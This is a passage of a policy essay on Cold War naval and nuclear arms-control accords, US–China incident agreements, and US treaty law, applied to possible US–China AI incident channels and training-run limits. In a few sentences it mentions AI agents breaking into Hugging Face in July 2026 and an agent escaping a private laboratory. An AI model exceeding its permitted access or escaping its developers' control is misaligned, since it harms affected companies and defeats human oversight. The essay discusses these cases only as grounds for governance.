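The agreement did not prevent deliberate harassment. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, near the island of Sakhalin. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, another American admiral found the Soviet delegation eager to repair the damage.

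On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in order to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. The 1972 agreement did not apply because it covers only the high seas. The two governments settled the legal question separately in September 1989, when the Soviet Union accepted that warships may pass through territorial waters without permission or notice if the passage is innocent, meaning it does not threaten the coastal state.

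Dangerous flying became common again after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Among the cases Moss lists, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots in February 2017, and a fighter came within about 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea that November. The November incident happened even though the two sides had discussed violations at a review in Rhode Island in July.

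Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put more strain on the agreement. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, then struck and destroyed it. The 1972 text covers only manned aircraft, but Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this behaviour would have violated the agreement if the drone had had a crew. Winkler described the agreement as still in place in December 2023, but it is much less clear whether the two navies have continued the annual review.

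### The critics

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more critical of the negotiations. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he argues from American records that both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way suited their other aims. He concludes that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" and did not relieve tension.

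The records of 1971 support the first half of Zhang's criticism. Sonnenfeldt wanted to protect American intelligence-gathering, the Americans refused any minimum distance, and the Soviets withheld approval to get aircraft discussed. But neither side had promised to stop spying. If the same surveillance continued with fewer collisions, the confrontation had changed form as the negotiators wanted. The criticism works better against people who treat the agreement as proof that the two navies had become partners.

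### Why copying it for China has worked less well

Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed accords of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and China have also signed several, with much poorer results.

The first was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, says that it avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. It created regular meetings like those under the 1972 agreement but contained no detailed rules for ships and no system of signals. American officers came to the meetings to discuss how to keep ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

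Later texts filled many of the gaps. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies endorsed a voluntary code of signals for unplanned encounters. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for ships, including a provision from the 1972 agreement against simulated attacks. The two countries added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015. Close encounters continued nevertheless, including a Chinese fighter's approach to an American B-52 bomber in 2023.

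Redden and Saunders had argued in 2012 that the existing rules were sufficient for ships and that the trouble came from a dispute over surveillance. The United States regards military surveillance more than 12 miles from another country's coast as lawful. China claims the right to restrict it throughout its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 miles wide where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. Most American surveillance of China from the sea takes place in that zone, and China wants it to stop.

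A rule that made encounters safe would work against China's aim because fear of a collision, as with the hotline, helps to keep American forces at a distance. One Chinese officer told Americans that national security mattered more to his side than the safety of its own crews. By 1972 the Soviet Union was sending its own spy ships close to the American coast, so it needed the same protection that it gave American ships. But China had little surveillance of that kind that the Americans could disrupt.

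Pedrozo opposed a full US–China version for this reason and several others. He expected China to use the negotiations to demand stand-off distances, as the Soviet Union had, and doubted that Washington would again refuse. He thought a formal agreement would give the Chinese navy an unearned status as the American navy's equal. He also considered the model too hostile for a relationship that both governments called cooperative, and argued that China broke its existing promises.

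His most practical objection was that an agreement between navies would not have applied to the cargo ships and fishing boats that harassed American ships. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable of an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, and then stopped in front of it. Chinese government vessels were directing them, but the naval ship on the scene took no direct part. Fishing boats harassed another American ship that May.

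Some of these objections are weaker now. China had no aircraft carrier in service when Pedrozo wrote, and its navy has since become the largest in the world by number of ships. Neither government now calls the relationship mainly cooperative. Redden and Saunders thought China's attitude might change over 10 to 15 years as its fleet began to operate far from home, but Shugart still described a growing number of close encounters in 2024.

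Jones (2019), an American naval officer, proposed that the two governments re-sign the 1998 accord, which their defence ministries had signed. Winkler made a similar case in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He noted that Chinese leaders had repeatedly ordered their defence ministry to break off the agreed meetings, usually over Taiwan, and thought that an agreement binding the whole government might be harder to suspend. But he also quoted Admiral Samuel Paparo, who believed that Chinese crews were behaving aggressively because they had been ordered to. An agreement between governments would help only if the leaders who gave those orders wanted the aggression to stop.

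### Rules for craft without crews

Several proposals would extend such rules to autonomous military machines. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for craft at sea and in the air. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise it, took up the idea in its final report the same year.

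Horowitz and Scharre give two reasons for using the naval model. The first is that an autonomous drone is in a similar position to a ship's captain out of contact with his superiors. Such captains used to decide a great deal for themselves, and navies developed rules for how their ships should treat each other. The second is that outsiders can see what a drone does even though they cannot read its software, so each side could check compliance by watching.

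They would like the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state that broke them would hurt itself. For example, a government could announce that its autonomous ships never fire first but always fire back. If every government did this, none would gain by shooting at another's autonomous ships. The agreement might also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas, a direct line for incidents, and zones closed to autonomous craft. Closing the most disputed areas would be the most useful, but a government may refuse to withdraw its drones from waters it claims.

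Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals. A fighter pilot can tip his wing to show that he is carrying real missiles, but a light that means "no human is controlling this" proves nothing, because anyone can switch it on. Even an accurate signal could be misunderstood and cause trouble, since many systems switch between several levels of autonomy during one mission.

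Rules for drones could fail in the same way as a rule for warships did in the First World War. The old law of naval warfare required a warship to stop a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this risked being destroyed. Submarine commanders abandoned the rule because it took away the main advantage of their new weapon.

Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, looks for gaps in the existing US–China texts. The 2014 memorandum's definition of warships seems to leave out ships without crews. The memorandum forbids shining a light at another ship's bridge, but an uncrewed ship may have nobody there to dazzle. It has no rule against the equivalent acts of blinding the ship's cameras or jamming the link to its operators. An uncrewed ship may also be unable to answer a call on the usual radio frequencies.

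He sets out three ways to fill the gaps. The United States could declare on its own that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could agree with China on small amendments. Or the two could negotiate further measures, such as a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft and a way to announce that one has "gone rogue". He prefers rules that let each side see whether the other is complying.

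Shugart doesn't expect these rules to do much in a full crisis, when a government might deliberately shoot down a drone to show resolve without killing anyone. The lack of a crew is an advantage in that case, but it also removes a reason for restraint that both navies had in 1972, when a collision could drown their own sailors.

### Who would meet whom

For military drones, the obvious counterparts to the two navies are each country's armed forces, which own the craft, choose the commanders and can change the orders. Like the Soviet admiral who promised to punish his pilot, they have the power to do what they promise.

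Private companies build and run most of the systems that might cause an AI catastrophe, and an agreement between armed forces like the 1972 one would not cover them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not belong to any armed force, and a meeting of American and Chinese officers could not have changed how OpenAI tested its models. Pedrozo found the same gap in the South China Sea, where a naval agreement would not have covered the cargo ships and trawlers that did the harassing.

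Under the law of the sea, a state must ensure that ships flying its flag sail safely, whoever owns them. Governments could likewise take responsibility for AI developers based on their territory, and technical officials from each side could meet to review incidents. Those officials would need the power to get records from the companies and to order changes. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has so far run through finance and trade officials, who are less directly involved with AI systems than admirals are with their ships.

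The AI companies' safety engineers come closest to having the shared expertise of the naval officers of 1972. They could tell a careless test from a deliberate attack, and probably agree on what went wrong. But their employers compete, an account of a failure could reveal how a model works, and the two governments may not want their leading companies to talk to each other without an official present. Confidentiality would also be harder to keep. A Soviet admiral could admit a violation because only the two navies would hear of it, but an AI agent may harm a company or hospital whose customers or patients have a right to know.

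## Executive agreement or ratified treaty

Officials would need legal authority to promise a rival that they would get records from companies and review AI incidents, and to keep that promise. In the United States that authority depends on the form of the agreement. President Nixon's Moscow summit in May 1972 produced agreements in three forms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, needed the Senate's consent and got it by 88 votes to 2. The Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that froze the number of missile launchers for five years, went to both houses of Congress and passed the Senate by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect on the day Warner and Gorshkov signed it, without a vote in Congress.

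### Who consents and who can leave

| Form | Who consents | What it binds | Who can end it on the American side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | The country, in international law; sometimes American courts as well | The President, according to the executive branch, if the treaty's terms allow it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities of both houses | The country, in international law; people and companies too, if the approving law covers them | Congress can repeal its law; scholars disagree about the President |
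| Sole executive agreement | The President alone | The country, in international law; at home, mainly the executive branch | The President, under the agreement's terms |
| Political commitment | The President or an official acting for him | Nobody, in law | The President, at any time |

The second and third forms are both executive agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) adds another kind, which a President makes under an existing treaty. Of the four accords, only the test ban and the Outer Space Treaty went to the Senate, which approved them by 80 to 19 and 88 to 0.

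A treaty is a contract with another country and may also be law inside the United States. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) explains that if Congress later passes a law that contradicts a treaty, American courts follow the newer law, but the United States still owes the other party what it promised.

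A President needs 67 votes to join a treaty if every senator is present, but may be able to leave it without a Senate vote. The Justice Department's opinion records the executive branch's view that he can end a treaty on his own, in accordance with its terms. In a 1979 case, senators challenged President Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and four Supreme Court justices called the dispute a political question that courts should not decide.

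The legal scholar Oona Hathaway thinks a President would generally find it harder to leave an agreement that Congress had approved. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) reports that others doubt this, because most agreements contain a withdrawal clause that a President can use whatever the agreement's form. In one random sample from the UN's treaty collection, 70 percent of agreements had such a clause.

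### When the law requires a vote

In the 1961 act that created the arms control agency, Congress restricted what a President could promise about weapons without its consent. The rule, now 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), bars any action that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant manner. The exceptions are a treaty or a law authorising the step, which Nixon requested from Congress for the Interim Agreement.

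Congress added the condition about military significance in 1994, after the four accords. Before that, the rule covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit the armed forces or armaments, however small.

Even the stricter form of the rule clearly did not cover the Hotline Agreement, because the agreement did not require either side to give up a weapon or leave one unused.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a closer case, because it barred captains from aiming their guns at passing ships, and one could call that a limit on the armed forces. But "limit" appeared in the rule alongside "disarm" and "reduce", which suggests that Congress meant the size and equipment of the forces. After 1972 the US Navy had as many ships and guns as before and could still sail anywhere on the high seas. A fixed minimum distance between ships, which the Americans refused, would have made that reading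 harder to defend.

The rule also applies only to steps that "obligate" the country, so it doesn't cover political commitments. The Kennedy administration could therefore support the 1963 UN resolution on weapons in orbit without Senate approval, whereas President Johnson asked the Senate to approve the Outer Space Treaty.

A President determined to avoid Congress might also argue that he was acting under the Constitution, since the rule covers action under "this chapter or any other Act". That argument would be risky for an agreement meant to last, because the other party could not be sure that the next President would accept it.

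Presidents cannot always choose which form an agreement takes. In May 1997 the Senate unanimously approved changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but attached a condition. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton to Submit ABM Amendments to the Senate* reports that the condition required Senate consent to a separate planned agreement, which would make Russia and three other former Soviet republics successors to the ABM Treaty. Because the President wanted the changes to the European treaty, senators could use them to get a vote on an agreement he might otherwise have concluded alone.

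In November 1996 the Justice Department advised that the Constitution does not reserve substantial changes to treaties for the Senate. In its view, Congress can pass an ordinary law authorising the President to make such changes, even to an arms control treaty, if the other parties agree. Majorities in both houses could therefore approve an AI accord that limited armaments.

### What Congress gets to see

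In August 1972, three months after the Moscow summit, Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act. It lets Presidents keep making executive agreements but requires them to send Congress the text of each within 60 days after it takes effect. Compliance was inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* describes how researchers sued for government records and found large numbers of agreements that officials had never published or had reported late.

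The act did not cover political commitments, which governments were using more and more. Congress extended it to cover some of them in December 2022. According to a summary in the Congressional Record (2022), the Secretary of State must now send Congress a list at least once a month of all new international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments". Congress must also receive the texts and an explanation of the legal authority for each, and the State Department must publish the texts within 120 days unless an exception applies.

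A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it. The State Department therefore has wide discretion. The law also exempts non-binding texts concluded by the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

For AI, the choice of department therefore affects how much the public learns. If the Treasury or the State Department put the working rules of the US–China incident channel into a non-binding text, Congress could demand to see it. If the Pentagon agreed on non-binding rules for drones with the Chinese defence ministry, as it did for ships in 2014, it would not have to report them under this law. Secrecy might help officers speak frankly, but it would also keep legislators from noticing a bad agreement.

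### Do treaties last longer?

Executive agreements are easier to make than treaties, but one theory holds that Presidents sometimes choose treaties because the difficulty is useful. A President who spends months winning over two thirds of the Senate shows the other government that he is serious and that his opponents at home have accepted the deal. In 2002 Vladimir Putin wanted nuclear cuts in a formal treaty, although President Bush would have settled for something less formal, and the Senate approved the treaty by 94 to 0. Hathaway disagrees, finding no rational basis for how the United States chooses between the two forms.

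Nyarko tested it by measuring how long agreements last. He took agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and checked when each one disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements. He then compared treaties with agreements approved by Congress, using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long groups of patients live. It estimates the chance *h* that an agreement still on the list will drop off in a given year. If *h* stayed constant, the share left after *t* years would be

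$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

Small differences in the rate at which agreements end each year add up. With invented rates of 2 percent for treaties and 4 percent for other agreements, 67 percent of the treaties would still be in force after 20 years but only 44 percent of the others. Nyarko found that treaties do last longer, even after he accounted for other influences, such as which President had signed. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a Cambridge University Press post about Nyarko's article, compares the treaty to a "pinky promise".

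Koremenos (2019), a political scientist, replied that how long an agreement lasts is not the same as how serious the commitment was. An agreement can leave the list because a government broke with it, because its purpose was achieved, or because a newer agreement replaced it. The Interim Agreement of 1972 was supposed to last five years, so its short duration is no evidence of how seriously Nixon took it. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for subjects they already expect to be permanent, and statistical controls correct for this only if they capture that expectation.

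The study is even less applicable to the hotline or the naval agreement, since Congress approved neither and Nyarko's main comparison is with agreements it did approve. Both have lasted for more than half a century, so an agreement that both sides find useful and easy to keep can apparently last without Senate approval. A large Senate majority does not protect an agreement that a later President considers a burden. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, though the Senate had approved them by 88 to 2 and 93 to 5.

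### The price of a senator's support

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), examine what a President has to pay for those votes. In their model, a politician *i* judges military spending by

$$U_i = (1-m_D) + g_i\,\frac{m_D}{m_D+m_F}$$

Here *m<sub>D</sub>* is the share of national resources the country spends on its armed forces, and *m<sub>F</sub>* is the same share for its rival. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else. The second part is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are contesting, multiplied by *g<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how much the politician cares about it. The value of *g<sub>i</sub>* is high for hawks and low for doves.

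Suppose both countries spend 25 percent on arms. A politician with a *g* of 1 would keep spending at 25 percent as long as the rival did. A dove with a *g* of 0.64 would cut it to 15 percent even if the rival cut nothing. That makes a dovish President hard to trust on arms control, because he might sign a deal knowing the other side would cheat. Most senators lack the information to judge the deal themselves, and they learn little from his signature. A hawk's signature reassures them more, since he would not want the cuts unless the rival was going to make them too.

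A dovish President can solve the problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject and whose colleagues follow his lead. The senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows the President made a concession to get it, because the senator would demand a larger one to support an unsafe deal.

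Nixon had little trouble with SALT I. Carter was close to winning support for SALT II by raising defence spending, but a series of crises worsened American views of the Soviet Union, and he withdrew the treaty in 1980. The Senate approved Bush's 2002 treaty unanimously, but it approved Obama's New START by 71 to 26, with the votes of only 32 percent of Republicans, after he agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

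Two pairs of agreements are weak evidence, particularly since relations with Moscow changed between the agreements in each pair. But the 1963 test ban worked in a similar way. Kennedy won ratification partly by accepting the safeguards the Joint Chiefs wanted in return for their support. Kreps and colleagues don't count concessions made to win the Chiefs' support, so a treaty can require more concessions than their premium includes.

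They also expect polarisation to make treaties harder to ratify, especially for Democratic Presidents, and to make executive agreements more tempting. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Only 7 percent of Republican senators supported it.

### Sixteen years for a treaty nobody voted against

The Senate can approve treaties quickly. It approved the 1963 test ban about seven weeks after the signing and the Outer Space Treaty after three months. But it took 16 years to approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Nixon signed that treaty in July 1974, and the Senate approved it in 1990 by 98 to 0.

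Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976 and sent both treaties to the Senate, which did not vote on them. Jimmy Carter preferred to negotiate a ban on all tests. Ronald Reagan's officials wanted stronger verification first, arguing that the United States could not tell whether Soviet tests were staying under the limit. In 1990, under George H. W. Bush, the two governments agreed on ways to measure each other's larger explosions at the test site, and the Senate then approved both treaties.

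The delay made the verification problem worse. Under the 1974 text, the two sides would exchange geological data about their test sites only after ratification. American officials complained that they could not measure Soviet tests well enough, but the Soviet Union had not yet shared the data that would have made estimates from a distance more accurate.

The US and Soviet governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, so it operated as a political commitment for the next 14 years, though US officials repeatedly suspected the Soviets of breaking it.

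Kreps and colleagues would predict an easy vote on a treaty that a Republican President had signed, and the 1990 vote was unanimous. But a list of votes leaves out the years when Presidents chose not to ask for one. Changes of President and the argument about verification probably contributed more to the delay than the Senate's two-thirds rule did.

A wait like that would do more harm to a limit on AI training, because the limit would loosen almost fivefold in two years at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply. An AI treaty would need a limit that the parties could revise without returning to the Senate each time, but senators might refuse to give up that control.

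### An incident channel

A President could set up an AI incident channel alone, as either a binding executive agreement or a political commitment. Like the hotline, it would require equipment, staff and a promise to keep both ready, and it would not reduce the armed forces or their weapons. The announcements of September 2026 did not go to the Senate, and the law did not require it.

Making the agreement binding would add little if the parties promised only to keep a hotline open. China left calls unanswered on hotlines it had agreed to, for political reasons that a more formal text would not have removed. Binding status would matter more for a duty to report incidents. If Washington concealed an incident that a binding agreement clearly covered, Beijing could accuse it of breaking international law.

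But a President can promise only what his government can deliver. He can order the Pentagon to report a runaway drone. If an agent escapes from a private laboratory, he may not know about it, and signing an agreement with China would not make the company tell him. He might reach some companies through government contracts or existing emergency powers. A general duty to report would need a law, which Congress could pass by simple majorities without voting on the agreement itself.

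### A limit on training runs

Suppose instead that the United States and China agree to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing. Whether section 2573 applies depends on whether a company's data centre counts as part of the "armaments of the United States". The section does not define "armaments".

In ordinary English, armaments are weapons, and a chatbot company's computers belong to the company. Section 2576 of the same chapter supports this reading. It requires government agencies to share information about certain programmes, including any that involve "technology with potential military application", which shows that Congress used a broader phrase when it wanted to cover more than weapons.

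The opposite reading gets stronger the more the armed forces depend on the same models. A ban on all large training runs would also stop the Pentagon from training a model for intelligence analysis or for planning cyberattacks, which could well be a militarily significant limit on the armed forces. Officials who argue that the country's military future depends on leading in AI would find it awkward to tell the Senate that capping AI has no military importance. An exemption for military training would avoid the problem but leave China little reason to trust the accord.

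A President who won the argument about armaments would still need Congress to bind the companies. The 1963 test ban was simpler because the government ran the tests it gave up, so Kennedy could order them to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic are private businesses, and the President cannot make a training run a crime by signing an international agreement. A ratified treaty alone might not be enough either. The Justice Department notes that some treaties become law in American courts only after Congress passes implementing legislation. A ban that required licences, inspections and fines would almost certainly need such legislation.

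The law would have to define which training runs it covers and specify who counts the computing when several companies share the work. It would also have to give an agency the power to demand records and stop a run, while protecting trade secrets from competitors and China. An executive order could do part of this under existing statutes, but President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs lasted only until his successor revoked it.

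Since both houses would have to vote anyway, the simplest route would be a single law that approved the agreement and set the domestic rules. This law would satisfy section 2573, if that section applied, and would need majorities in both houses instead of two-thirds of the Senate, although ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes. A separate treaty might persuade Beijing that the promise would outlast one President, but it would require a second and harder vote.

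Whether the accord is an executive agreement or a ratified treaty, a hawkish senator whose support the President needed might ask for money for military AI in return, just as Obama's critics asked for new nuclear weapons. If that money went to military work that the accord permitted, the United States could end up developing civilian AI more slowly and weapons faster.

### Talking without signing

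The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), published a week before one of Trump's meetings with Xi, advises the United States to hold talks with China but not sign an agreement. R Street, a Washington think tank, supports regular dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but fears that talks will drift into binding limits that only one side keeps. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a warning, because five powers agreed to limit their battleships, and by the time Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. Its second warning is that the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

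R Street thinks both dangers apply to AI. Counting a model's parameters reveals little about its abilities, and outsiders can't tell research that complies with an agreement from research that breaks it. The article also objects to the Treasury's role in the talks because finance officials might produce binding commitments and measurable targets to have something to show at a summit.

The historical cases support the warning less well than they seem to. Japan announced its withdrawal and remained bound for two more years, and battleships take so long to build that its rivals could anticipate the buildup. The Soviet programme was a disaster for the convention, but the United States had already given up biological weapons. Nixon renounced them in 1969, more than two years before the signing, because he thought the country did not need them. Without the convention, Moscow could have built the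 same weapons openly.

R Street also praises the Cold War hotline, which was a signed and binding agreement with technical annexes. A rule against signing anything would have excluded it. Each side can also describe an unsigned understanding differently, as the two governments did with the Shenzhen talks on military AI. A written text would at least have settled what each leader had accepted.

The objection about verification is much harder to answer when the agreement would limit training. Inspectors could count chips and computing time, the closest AI equivalents to naval tonnage, but they would need more access than either government has offered. Until they have that access, a signed cap would require each side to restrain its own companies without being able to check the other's. A signed incident channel does not carry this risk, because a country deceived through the channel would not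 have given up any computing power.

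## What the accords restrained and what followed from them

*Compliance* means doing what an agreement requires, and *depth* is how much the agreement changes a state's behaviour. A state can comply perfectly with an agreement that has no depth. Switzerland, for example, has no aircraft carriers, so it could keep a promise not to send any to the Pacific without changing anything it does.

Compliance is easier to measure than depth, because anyone who knows what a state did can compare it with the agreement's text. To measure depth, we have to estimate what the state would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe.

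### Why good compliance may mean little

By the early 1990s several scholars, among them the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had noticed that governments keep most of their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration, and economic or social change, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness instead of punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the finding but think these scholars, whom they call the managerial school, drew the wrong lesson from it.

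Governments choose which agreements to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that they chose easy agreements.

Downs and colleagues support this with a model in which two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Both gain from the agreement, but each could gain more for one round by cheating. If one cheats, the other suspends its own cuts for *n* rounds. In simplified form, the threat deters cheating if

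$$b\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^n) \;\ge\; d$$

Here *b* is what the agreement is worth to a country in each round, *d* is the extra gain from cheating once, and δ, which discounts later rounds, is 0.95. A country that cheats loses about 1.85*b* from a two-round punishment and 19*b* from a permanent one. Deeper tariff cuts raise *d* faster than *b*, so they need longer punishments. In the model, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

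The arms control record fits this pattern fairly well. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues consider the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and it also had the most violations. Japan broke the treaty's limits systematically and often in secret.

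The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut long-range ones at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they required deep cuts but contained no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts may be less deep than they look, since the political system that had built the Soviet weapons no longer existed. They may be right, but then judging an agreement's depth depends heavily on guessing what would have happened without it. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

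The two schools can explain the same success differently. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead, and almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive. The managerial school credits openness, since an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Both probably mattered. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, argue that compliance with environmental rules improves most when governments appeal both to a state's interests and to its sense of how it ought to behave.

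An agreement can also come to restrain its parties more after they sign it. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, neither had the technology or the money for a large missile defence, so they gave up little. As the technology improved, the treaty prevented more. Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996 that they expected the stronger party to put growing pressure on such a treaty, and the United States left it in 2002.

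### American and Soviet tests before and after 1963

The table breaks down the yearly totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* by where the explosions took place. "Above ground" includes a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, above ground | US, underground | Soviet, above ground | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
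| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The Soviet Union had to change its testing methods more than the United States did. By the end of 1963, it had tested underground only twice, while the United States had done so 132 times.

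In the ten years from 1964, the United States conducted 389 nuclear tests, up from 304 in the previous ten, while the Soviet Union conducted 174, down from 213. The earlier decade included a pause of almost three years, so its totals somewhat understate how fast both countries were testing when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Even so, about two thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after that year.

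One way to estimate depth is to assume that a state would otherwise have kept doing what it was doing when it signed. In 1962 the two countries exploded 117 bombs above ground, and from 1964 none. The Pentagon also expected to be ready for another atmospheric series by mid-1964. The treaty was therefore deep for atmospheric tests but had little depth for nuclear testing as a whole.

The treaty contained no penalty for atmospheric tests, but the parties had an informal one. The Joint Chiefs had insisted that the United States stay ready to resume such tests, and Soviet leaders knew that if they broke the ban, the Americans could soon do the same.

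### Cleaner air and growing arsenals

By the mid-1960s, radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air had almost doubled. It then declined as the oceans and plants absorbed it. People's average dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 at about 0.1 millisievert, roughly a twentieth of the natural dose, and fell by more than 90 percent over the following decades.

The treaty caused only part of that decline, because most debris settles within a few years and any long pause would have brought the dose down. The treaty made the pause permanent for the two countries responsible for most of the fallout. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Atomic Archive's table *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts their atmospheric explosions at about 32 megatons in all, compared with 388 for the United States and the Soviet Union.

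The ban had much less effect on weapons development. Tests did get smaller. The average Soviet test in the atmosphere exceeded a megaton, while the average underground test was less than a tenth as large. That made it hard to develop very large bombs, but the United States and the Soviet Union were already building smaller warheads for missiles. Cameron reports that McNamara privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that their two countries should "continue to expand their forces" under the treaty.

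### Depth in the other three accords

The hotline agreement has depth to the extent that leaders used the line to send messages they would otherwise have sent later or not at all. Keeping the line open shows that the parties complied, but not that the agreement changed their behavior. Johnson's 1967 message about the *Liberty*, which may have prevented a misunderstanding, is better evidence that it did.

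Downs and colleagues group the Outer Space Treaty with the Antarctic and Seabed treaties, which preserved the existing situation, and they see little significance in its record of compliance. They accept that a rival's formal promise offers some reassurance. They also suggest that each side probably expected retaliation if it broke such a treaty. If Russia now wants a nuclear weapon that can destroy satellites, the treaty's weapons clause may require more restraint than it first did, as happened with the ABM Treaty.

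Captains sometimes violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which suggests it required something they would not always have done anyway. The navies also changed particular practices after complaints. The agreement changed their behavior only slightly, and the disputed counts of incidents cannot establish by how much.

### Did the 1963 ban lead to more, or take its place?

Supporters of narrow accords often describe them as steps toward broader ones. Their best example is the 1963 test ban, because further treaties followed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, and a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests was agreed in 1974 but did not enter into force until 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. The preambles to the 1968 and 1996 treaties recall the aim, declared by the parties to the 1963 ban,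 of ending all tests.

Cameron's history supports a connection between the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that joined the ban would find it much harder to develop a bomb, and the superpowers particularly wanted to stop West Germany from having one. But the ban did not settle how West Germany would take part in NATO's nuclear planning. The United States wanted a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, and the Soviet Union objected. They compromised in late 1966, after China had tested its bomb and India seemed to be moving toward one. The United States dropped the fleet plan, and the Soviet Union accepted West Germany's permanent place in NATO's nuclear consultation group.

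The connection with the CTBT is weaker, since it came 33 years after the 1963 treaty. Talks began in 1994, after Russia had stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992. The end of the Cold War explains this timing better than the earlier treaty does.

Critics argue that the partial test ban of 1963 took the place of a complete one. They say people had opposed testing mainly because of fallout and lost interest once the explosions moved underground, which let governments test for another three decades without much protest.

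Events in Kazakhstan offer some support for this. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. People there learned that an underground test could still contaminate the air, and within weeks they formed a mass movement against testing. The site closed in August 1991.

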